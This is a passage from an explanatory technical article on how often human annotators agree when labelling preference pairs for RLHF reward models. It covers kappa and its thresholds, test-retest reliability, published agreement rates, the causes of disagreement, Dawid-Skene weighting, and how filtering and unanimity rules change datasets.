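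a = q² + (1 − q)²

This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)², so q = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2 if annotators do better than guessing. If two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs, 2a − 1 is 0.452, its square root is 0.672, and q is about 0.84. With balanced sides, 2a − 1 equals kappa, so a kappa of 0.6 implies that each annotator is right 89% of the time.

A reward model that always picked the better response would score 84% against single labels from these annotators, because 16% of the labels are wrong. A second annotator would match the same labels 72.6% of the time, since both people make mistakes. A reward model can therefore score above the rate of human agreement without judging better than a person. Under the same assumptions, a reward model that scores 75% on these labels picks the better response about 87% of the time.

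The limit applies only when each test label comes from one annotator. If each label were instead the majority vote of three such annotators, it would be right 93% of the time, and the highest expected score would also be 93%.

Real pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators are always right on half the pairs and guess on the other half. They agree on 75% of pairs, which gives an accuracy of 85% under the formula, but each annotator is right only 75% of the time. More generally, if two annotators drawn at random from the same pool agree with probability a, the best achievable score on single labels lies between a and the value from the formula. For 72.6% agreement, the range is about 73% to 84%. The upper end applies if all pairs are equally difficult, and the lower end if annotators either all agree or split evenly on every pair. Preference data contains both obvious and very close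 pairs, so 84% is probably too high.

Shared biases cause larger errors when accuracy is inferred from agreement. Suppose that all annotators choose a longer but worse response in 20% of pairs, and that each is independently right 80% of the time on the rest. They agree on 74% of pairs, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 85%, but it is actually 64%. A reward model that always picked the better response would score 64% on their labels, while one that copied their bias but was otherwise always right would score 84%. Agreement still limits how well a model can predict the labels, but in this example the less accurate model scores higher.

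The assumption of independent error also requires that one response in each pair is better for everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that over 75% of the disagreements they studied involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, which means many were differences in taste rather than mistakes. A model that knew something about the annotator could predict such choices and exceed the limit, which is one reason not to treat human agreement as a hard ceiling. James repeats this warning from earlier work.

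### Repeating a pair

Test-retest agreement is how often an annotator makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. Comparing it with agreement between annotators helps separate noise from differences in taste. If annotators repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 70% of the time, much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. If both figures are 70%, random variation in each person's choices can explain the disagreement.

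For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the pairs (68%). They could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so this figure isn't directly comparable with agreement rates from forced choices.

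A delay before repeating a comparison makes annotators less likely to answer from memory. Reversing the order of the responses exposes annotators who always pick the left one, because they switch responses on every repeat. If the order stayed the same, they would appear perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used both precautions for its similarity ratings. In 24 repeats, annotators gave the same overall rating 16 times and never moved by more than one point.

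Asking for a preference in a different way can change the answer about as often as asking a different person. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had their students rate each response separately, and inferred a preference from the two ratings. These inferred preferences matched the same student's direct choice in 60% of cases, hardly more than the 59% agreement between two different students who both chose directly.

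An annotator who always picks the longer response has perfect test-retest agreement, so consistency doesn't establish accuracy. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) gives the same warning about language models as annotators. In its test, a model scoring sections of research papers repeated its own scores more reliably than people repeated theirs, but it could have been repeating a bias.

### Comparing annotators with experts or known answers

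A gold question has a label known in advance, for example because a program checked both solutions or someone planted an error in one response. The share of gold questions an annotator gets right directly estimates their accuracy on pairs of that kind. It gives little information about their accuracy on pairs whose responses are closer in quality, and many preference pairs have no answer that could be used as a gold label.

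Teams often measure an annotator's accuracy against an expert's labels, but experts also make mistakes. If an annotator is right 84% of the time and an expert 95% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on about 81% of pairs, so the comparison slightly understates the annotator's accuracy. If the two share a bias, the comparison can overstate it.

A group average is a weaker substitute for a known correct answer. *LLMEval* (2023) counted an annotator's score as correct if it was within one standard deviation of the mean score. This measures how typical an annotator is, so someone who notices an error that everyone else missed would do badly on it.

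### How many pairs need a second label

Labelling every pair twice doubles the cost, so teams often measure agreement on a small sample. For *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, three PhD students labelled 300 pairs. With n pairs and two annotators, the standard error of the raw agreement a is √(a(1 − a)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors above and below a. The table shows the uncertainty if the observed agreement is 72.6% and the sides are balanced.

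| Pairs labelled twice | Margin for raw agreement | Margin for kappa | Implied accuracy of each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.7 points | ±0.17 | 76–90% |
| 300 | ±5.0 points | ±0.10 | 80–87% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±0.06 | 81–86% |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points | ±0.04 | 82–85% |

With 300 pairs, a team can't reliably distinguish 70% agreement from 75%. The values in the last column also depend on the assumptions that all pairs are equally difficult and that annotators share no biases, and adding more pairs doesn't make those assumptions more likely to be true.

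Comparisons between subgroups are even less certain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first graded "much better" (74%), but only 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (59%). The researchers cited this difference when they restricted their modelling to the stronger preferences. The 15-point difference is plausible, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +37 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since all 75 judgments came from ten people and one person's choices aren't independent.

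Kappa is especially unstable when one label is rare. In the example with the stronger model on the left, the value of 0.27 depended on three pairs in which both annotators chose the right side. With the total still at 88 agreements, one such pair would have given a kappa of 0.08, and five would have given 0.39.

Software can also give misleading confidence intervals. In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet shows that a widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which several statistics packages included, is invalid for constructing them. A simple alternative is to resample the pairs at random with replacement a few thousand times, recompute the coefficient each time, and see how much it varies.

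Averages can be reliable even when single labels are highly uncertain. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures preferences about advertising in responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates, a measure similar to a correlation, was about 0.97. According to the paper, this figure is not a ceiling on human performance. It shows only that the averages are reproducible, which can be true even if two people often disagree about a given pair.

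### Where "kappa above 0.6" comes from

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) proposed similar cut-offs, labelling kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called their divisions of kappa "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, a study in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They gave no evidence that a kappa of 0.6 separates usable data from unusable data. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

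The scale fits preference data poorly. Agreement on the 100 pairs in the earlier example would be "fair" in one layout and "substantial" in the other. Readers can also reasonably differ on whether a short or a detailed answer is better, whereas a patient either has multiple sclerosis or doesn't. Vach and Gerke add that the labels shouldn't be applied to AC1, since it is usually higher than kappa.

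A team can also reach the threshold by removing pairs rather than improving labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements, and weighted kappa for the graded preferences rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They took this as a sign that the remaining data was of high quality, but removing disagreements raises agreement even if the disagreements arose by chance.

Finally, a fixed kappa threshold favours easy pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model with balanced sides, a set of pairs whose true scores differ by 2 has an expected kappa of 0.58. A team that required at least 0.6 would reject this set, even though its pairs are close to the most informative ones in the earlier calculation. It would accept pairs whose scores differ by 6, which have an expected kappa of 0.99 but provide only about a fifth as much information.

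## What agreement rates have been found and why annotators disagree

Two people choosing between the same two responses usually pick the same one 60 to 80% of the time. Some of the most detailed figures come from Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They compared pairs of Reddit post summaries themselves and paid labellers to do the same. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement on responses to general instructions, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured it on Anthropic's dialogues in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *HREF* (2024) gives a rate for an instruction-following benchmark. The table also includes the repeated judgments from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

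| Source | Who was compared | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with each other | Reddit summaries | Raw, indifferent answers left out | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Summaries from one model | Same | 73 ± 4% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | Summaries from one model | Same | 77 ± 2% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who passed a screening test | General instructions | Raw | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
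| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who took no test | General instructions | Raw | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | Dialogues with an assistant | Raw | About 63% |
| *HREF* | Each annotator with the other three | General instructions | Leave-one-out | 67.0% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person after three days | Answers to their own queries | Raw, a tie on the repeat counts as a change | 68.0% |

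These rates don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, so it could be low because the workers were careless or because the two groups wanted different things from an answer. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which someone was indifferent, which removed some of the closest pairs. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data, counted half an agreement when only one annotator declared a tie. The result was also 72%, but annotators who fully agreed on only 64% of pairs would get the same score if one of them declared a tie on another 16%.

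The number of options affects agreement rates even more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers in an earlier study by Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. But they were choosing among four responses, so chance agreement was 25%. Corrected for chance, 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, which is equivalent to 73% agreement on a choice between two. That matches the rate among Stiennon's researchers. The two lower figures are equivalent to about 59% and 64%.

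In Ouyang et al.'s study, contractors who took no screening test agreed with each other more often than contractors who had passed one. This would be evidence against the test only if both groups had judged equally difficult pairs.

### Kappas before and after filtering

Zhang and colleagues calculated weighted kappas for the graded preferences in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct preferences for the HelpSteer2 responses and reported kappa at three stages of cleaning.

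| Dataset | Source | Annotations included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Zhang and colleagues | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from ratings | Zhang and colleagues | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, direct preferences | Wang and colleagues | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2, direct preferences | Wang and colleagues | Without outliers and disputed pairs | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2, direct preferences | Wang and colleagues | Also without pairs that average to zero | 0.878 |
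| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | Without outliers and disputed pairs | 0.890 |

The rise from 0.489 to 0.843 came entirely from selecting which annotations and pairs to keep. Each pair had three to five annotations on a scale from −3 to 3. NVIDIA kept the three that were closest together, then dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if the annotations were −3, −1, 2 and 3, NVIDIA would keep −1, 2 and 3, then drop the pair because they span four points.

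This procedure would produce high agreement even from random labels. Suppose five annotators toss coins to decide between "response 1 is better" and "response 2 is better". At least three must choose the same response, so the three closest annotations always agree perfectly. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference therefore doesn't show that its annotators agreed more than MultiPref's did. The unfiltered 0.489 is a fairer comparison with MultiPref's 0.268, although MultiPref, unlike HelpSteer2, allowed ties.

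For helpfulness ratings of single responses, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports an initial kappa of 0.465 and a kappa of 0.706 after reviewers checked the annotations, while the later NVIDIA paper reports 0.791. Judgments of the same collection of responses thus have seven published kappas, ranging from 0.389 to 0.878.

Kappa also falls when annotators use a narrower range of grades. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English and 0.896 for general prompts. The preferences also varied less for the multilingual prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.70 compared with 2.04. Multiplying 1 − κ by twice the variance gives a rough estimate of the average squared disagreement, which is 0.83 for the multilingual pairs and 0.87 for the general ones. The annotators therefore disagreed by about the same amount in both groups, and kappa was lower for the multilingual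 pairs because more of their preferences were close to zero.

### Closer responses, lower agreement

Agreement depends heavily on which pairs people judge. Stiennon's researchers agreed about 80% of the time on their easiest comparisons, between a human-written summary and one from an early model. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same model trained with reinforcement learning. On cases they had discussed with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can reveal an overlooked error, but people also give way to each other, so oversights may have caused less of the original disagreement than the 95% suggests.

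If all the pairs in each group had the same quality gap, the difference in true score under the Bradley-Terry model would be about 2.1 for the easiest comparisons and 1.2 for the hardest. By the earlier calculation, a label would then provide 97% of the maximum information on the easiest pairs and 60% on the hardest. The comparisons these researchers called easy were therefore not nearly as easy as the kangaroo sentence, and even their hardest were not toss-ups. The two groups also differed in who wrote the summaries, so the quality gap may not explain the whole 15-point difference.

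Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the quality gap strongly influences agreement, and illustrate this with two pairs of summaries from Stiennon's data. In one pair, the summaries were similar questions about where to go on a road trip, and each got 11 votes. In the other, all 22 votes went to a clear account of a relationship with a married man over a clumsier version that ended with a plea for help. Even 22 votes leave a lot of uncertainty about a close pair. An 11–11 split is compatible with 28 to 72% of annotators preferring the first summary, while a 22–0 result implies that at least 85% prefer the winner.

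People also contradict themselves more often on close pairs. In the small test-retest sample from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators repeated 74% of their "much better" choices but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. Someone can have a preference and still have a low repeat rate. An annotator who favours one response 75% of the time, choosing independently each time, will make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time.

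Equal ratings don't always mean that annotators have no preference. When the two responses in a HelpSteer2 pair had the same helpfulness score, annotators comparing them directly still favoured one in 45.5% of cases.

Some pairs are close only because large differences cancel out. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and about choosing her bridesmaids. One summary covers both worries but wrongly implies that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. More careful reading might not have settled the disagreement, because the choice depends on how much accuracy matters compared with coverage.

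Voting can remove some of this variation. Taking the majority of three labellers instead of one raised agreement with Stiennon's researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally difficult and everyone made independent mistakes at the same rate, agreement would have risen to 78%. If people always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would have stayed at 72%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from individual labellers, but this doesn't show whether they made mistakes or had unusual tastes, because voting overrules both.

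### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from differences in taste by reading the disputed pairs. They selected pairs in which annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

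They sorted the causes of disagreement into four classes: an unclear task, response style, refusals, and errors. The percentages are shares of the disputed pairs they coded, and add up to about 160% because a pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
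| Style | Length | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
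| Refusals | Capability | Declining or attempting a sum written in odd symbols | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Designing a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | Offering a method for finding prime numbers as the answer to a different problem | 14% | 24% |

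Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Some annotators seem to have wanted a short answer and others a long one, so length was more than a shortcut for judging quality. A reward model that gives every response a single score can't satisfy both groups.

The causes also need different remedies. A web search or an expert could settle a dispute about a false statement, but not one about the bean recipes. When a request is unclear, the developer could decide which interpretation to reward, or whether the model should ask for clarification.

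These shares don't fully establish how much of the disagreement reflects taste, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators for their reasons. If two responses differ greatly in length, the coders might attribute the disagreement to length even though one annotator clicked carelessly. The three coders agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The selection also left out conflicts between slight preferences, where chance probably plays a larger part. Test-retest data on the disputed pairs would be more direct evidence.

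### Choices that may not express a preference

Explaining disagreement by taste assumes that annotators have settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often lack them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion and had answered because they were asked.

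Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, and from measurement artifacts, such as a high rating for a response the annotator didn't read. They also point out that annotators with stable answers may understand a question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, they can disagree every time even though each is consistent.

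Much of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from 1 to 100. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for exactly the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The researchers chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

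It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. In the main analysis, 19.9% of 683 pairs of near-identical items differ by at least 15 points, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs do.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

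To measure inconsistency more broadly, they sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

ratio = (variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from all of that annotator's ratings)

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme are as scattered as a random selection, and a lower ratio means that they are more uniform. The researchers included a theme only if the annotator had rated at least five requests in it. Most annotators averaged below 1, which suggests that their ratings had some structure. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a team could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators.

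Annotators with low ratios rated the requests as 13.19 points more harmful on average than those with high ratios, and the correlation between ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But the ratio has a serious weakness, because the requests within a theme aren't equally harmful.

Suppose two annotators both give 0 to five harmless requests, then rate five harmful ones on the same theme. The first rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, in order of severity. The second gives them all 100. The first annotator's ratio is about 0.7 and the second's is 0, even though the first made no mistakes. The second annotator's average rating for the harmful requests is 40 points higher. The ratio and the harm ratings can therefore be negatively correlated even when every annotator is consistent.

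This paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of harm labels. These labels are majority judgments of whether a request is harmful, with ratings above 50 counting as harmful. The figure doesn't measure how many preference pairs have the wrong response marked as chosen. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per request, in which 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half of annotators took part and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. It doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. A comparison with a random half of the annotators would show how many labels change just because fewer people are available.

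The abstract also says that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 is the difference between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Even without the ratio, the repeated ratings show that some people give very different answers when asked the same question again. It is less clear how far this applies to preference pairs. Someone unsure how to use a 100-point scale might give a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next, yet still consistently prefer it to a rude reply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be more direct, and that people probably have stable preferences when the quality gap is clear. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

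### How well language-model judges agree with people

Language models agree closely with people when there is a known answer to check against. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering used a reference answer to judge whether solutions to math problems were correct. Their judgments matched those of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 90.9 to 94.8% of cases, depending on the dataset.

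Agreement is lower without such an answer, both among people and between people and models. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions. In that study, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses, with about five assessments each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 and the average human score, but 0.320 between one person and the average of the others.

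This doesn't establish that o3 judged better than people, since averaging removes individual mistakes but not shared biases. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they looked at the disagreements, though, and suggested that the crowdworkers may have lacked time or knowledge. *HREF* shows a similar result for pairs of responses. Given a human-written reference answer, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators 66.4% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 67.0% of the time.

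Judges do much worse when the right choice depends on who is asking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes 291 pairs where users strongly preferred either the personalised or the unpersonalised answer. GPT-5.2 matched the users' choice on 58.1% of these pairs, even though it could see the same personal information as the model that wrote the personalised answer. Always picking the unpersonalised answer would have scored 55.0%, and with so few pairs the 3.1-point difference could easily be chance.

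The errors tended to favour the personalised answer. Users preferred it in 45.0% of these pairs, but GPT-5.2 picked it in 67.2% when the researchers combined its choices from both presentation orders. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model, from the series that did well on RM-Bench, picked it in 81.1% and matched the user only 52.9% of the time.

Noise in the users' choices can't explain all of this, because the choices were fairly predictable. A simple model fitted to some participants' choices predicted 72.8% of other participants' choices, using 12 features such as length, headings and unwarranted assumptions about the user. The off-the-shelf judges, however, gave the wrong weight to personalisation.

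There is less evidence on how language model judges compare with experts on open-ended questions. When Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, they knew of no evidence on how well a language model acting as a specialist could match real specialists' preferences. They cited OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's continued hiring of human specialists as a sign that specialists' labels were still valuable.

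## How agreement is enforced during collection

A team can raise agreement, as measured by kappa, by helping annotators judge better through clearer instructions, training and evidence, or by removing the annotators and pairs that produce disagreement. Most projects do some of each. Removal also changes which pairs reach the reward model, since it disproportionately removes pairs whose responses are close in quality.

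### Guidelines and worked cases

Annotators first need to know what question they are answering. Ouyang and colleagues, whose labels trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, asked for responses that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that an annotator could take this as a request for company policy, their own view or their community's standards. Careful annotators who read it differently will disagree, and Coyne suspects that this partly explains the field's low agreement rates.

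A good guideline settles predictable disputes in advance. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. An agent sometimes gives a correct answer without having looked it up, and some annotators would pass such a run while others would fail it. The guidelines counted these runs as failures. The annotators judged single runs rather than comparing two responses, but preference projects use the same controls.

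Worked examples show annotators how to apply the rules. Coyne reports that Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept a chat channel open for questions about hard cases.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had language models draft a separate guideline for each pair. The models also recorded the type of task, the qualities a good response should have, whether the preference was objective and how controversial it was. When people checked 500 of these records, they accepted 96% of the task types and 87% of the judgments about objectivity, and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

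### Screening and calibration

Teams often test annotators before hiring them. In OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, as Coyne describes it, candidates flagged sensitive speech in a small curated set, ranked responses that the researchers had also ranked, and wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded. Candidates also assessed their own ability to recognise speech that would be sensitive for different groups. The researchers applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgments.

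A cutoff like this is unreliable if the test is short. If candidates must get at least 15 of 20 questions right, someone with 85% accuracy has about a 7% chance of failing, and someone with 65% accuracy has about a 25% chance of passing. With 100 questions and the same 75% cutoff, fewer than 1% of the better candidates fail and about 2% of the weaker ones pass.

Some projects train annotators before testing them. The roughly 200 annotators for *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA's first dataset in the series, took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Sun and colleagues' six annotators, all graduate students in computer science, first used the applications themselves to learn what an agent could and couldn't do in them.

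In a calibration round, all the annotators label the same small batch and discuss where their answers differ, and the researchers then revise the guidelines. The team should measure agreement afterwards on new pairs. Stiennon's researchers had high agreement on cases they had discussed, but we can't infer from this how often they would have agreed on new ones.

### Gold questions and attention checks

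Once labelling starts, teams mix gold questions into the work to check whether annotators are still accurate. As in the screening test, a team needs dozens of answers to tell a poor annotator from an unlucky one. Gold questions also tend to be easy, so they don't measure accuracy on close pairs well.

An attention check tests only whether an annotator is reading. A team might repeat a pair with the sides reversed, or insert a line in a response telling the annotator to choose a particular option. Asking for written reasons serves a similar purpose. Sun and colleagues required them for every verdict, partly to discourage snap judgments and partly to help reviewers when annotators disagreed. But annotators can now have a language model write a plausible reason, so a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of careful reading than it used to be.

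### Estimating reliability without known answers

If annotators label some of the same pairs, a team can estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for doctors who had assessed the same patients. It relies on accurate annotators agreeing with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same large set of pairs, with the sides randomised. Ana and Ben agree on 68% of the pairs, Ana and Cleo on 59%, and Ben and Cleo on 54%. If each annotator is right at a fixed rate, q, and errors are independent, the earlier formula linking agreement a to accuracy becomes, for any two of them,

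2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.36 for Ana and Ben, 0.18 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.08 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's term, 0.36 × 0.18 / 0.08 = 0.81. That term is 0.9, so Ana is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for Ben and 60% for Cleo.

The method uses these estimates to weight each vote by log(q/(1 − q)), which gives 2.94 for Ana, 0.85 for Ben and 0.41 for Cleo. Ana's vote outweighs the other two combined, so the label follows hers even when both disagree with her, and in those cases she is right with a probability of 84%. A simple majority vote would be less accurate than Ana alone, at 86% of all pairs compared with her 95%.

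With more annotators and missing labels, there is no such shortcut, so Dawid and Skene's method works by repetition:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each pair.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional labels.
3. Recompute the probability of each label, using the weights above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each label in proportion to its probability, until the estimates stop changing.

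In the example, Ana at first appears to be right 86.5% of the time, because the majority sometimes wrongly overrules her. Her estimated accuracy dips slightly in the next rounds, but the others' fall faster, and after a few rounds her vote outweighs theirs. The full method also estimates a separate error rate for each true label, which helps when an annotator passes too many failed runs, for example.

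The method works only if annotators label enough of the same samples. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 annotators, and any two of them rarely worked on the same samples, so there would have been little data for comparing individuals. The method also assumes that each pair has one right answer, that annotators' errors are independent, and that each annotator is equally accurate on every pair. If most annotators prefer longer responses regardless of quality, the method will give the most weight to those who show that bias most consistently.

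### Monitoring and removing annotators

Teams use gold questions and agreement rates to decide whose labels to keep. For *HelpSteer2*, the vendor and the researchers removed the work of annotators whom they did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Across all filtering stages, they excluded about half of the annotations.

Annotators can disagree with others often because they were given harder pairs. Suppose every annotator labels easy pairs correctly 95% of the time and close pairs correctly 65% of the time. An annotator who receives only easy pairs will agree with others about 90% of the time, and one who receives only close pairs about 55% of the time. A team that removes people with low agreement would remove the second annotator, who is just as skilled as the first. It should assign pairs at random, or compare people only on pairs of similar difficulty.

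Anthropic's early project did much less to enforce agreement. Coyne notes that its researchers chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller set with more checking.

### Turning several labels into one

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine labels, but for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA averaged each pair's three closest grades. As described earlier, they removed 10% of the pairs because even those three grades spanned more than two points. They then excluded another 22% because the three grades averaged to about zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

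The grades ran from −3 to 3 with no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. If three annotators favour different responses but their grades span at most two points, every grade must be −1 or 1, and the average rounds to zero. The two filtering steps together therefore removed every pair on which the three retained annotators disagreed about the winner. With five annotators, the rule is looser because a pair that splits them three to two can survive. Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of filtering to HelpSteer3-Preference.

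Sun and colleagues had three annotators independently judge each of 1,128 runs, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Two senior reviewers then examined each of the other 282 together and reached a verdict by discussion instead of counting votes. They discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019. The whole process, including a later check of the hardest runs, took about 800 hours, or about 43 minutes for each of the original 1,128 runs.

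The disputed runs were the most useful part of the benchmark. Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 candidates for a harder subset, corrected 18 wrong labels, and kept 284 runs, most of which had split the annotators. The most accurate judge model's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the full benchmark to 69.7% on this subset. A team that kept only unanimous verdicts would have discarded most of these runs.

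### How a unanimity rule changes the data

Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 easy pairs, on which each annotator is right with a probability of 0.95, and 1,000 close pairs, on which each is right with a probability of 0.65. Three annotators label every pair independently. A pair survives a unanimity rule if all three are right or all three are wrong, which has a probability of

p³ + (1 − p)³

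This is 0.86 for an easy pair and 0.32 for a close one.

| Rule | Easy pairs kept | Wrong labels among them | Close pairs kept | Wrong labels among them | Easy share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 350 | 50% |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 7 | 1,000 | 282 | 50% |
| Unanimous three | 858 | Fewer than 1 | 318 | 43 | 73% |

With the rule, about 86% of the surviving close pairs have the right label, compared with 72% under a majority vote. But the rule discards more than two thirds of the close pairs, and easy pairs now make up 73% of the data. Most of the discarded close pairs had been labelled correctly by the majority, which got 718 close pairs right. Only 275 of those remain.

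The cleaner labels don't quite make up for the lost pairs. By the calculation used earlier to compare labellers, the 1,000 majority labels on close pairs are worth about 191 perfect labels, and the 318 unanimous ones about 169. A team might accept this small difference to get a smaller dataset. In practice, though, close pairs vary in difficulty, and the unanimous ones will mostly be the easier ones.

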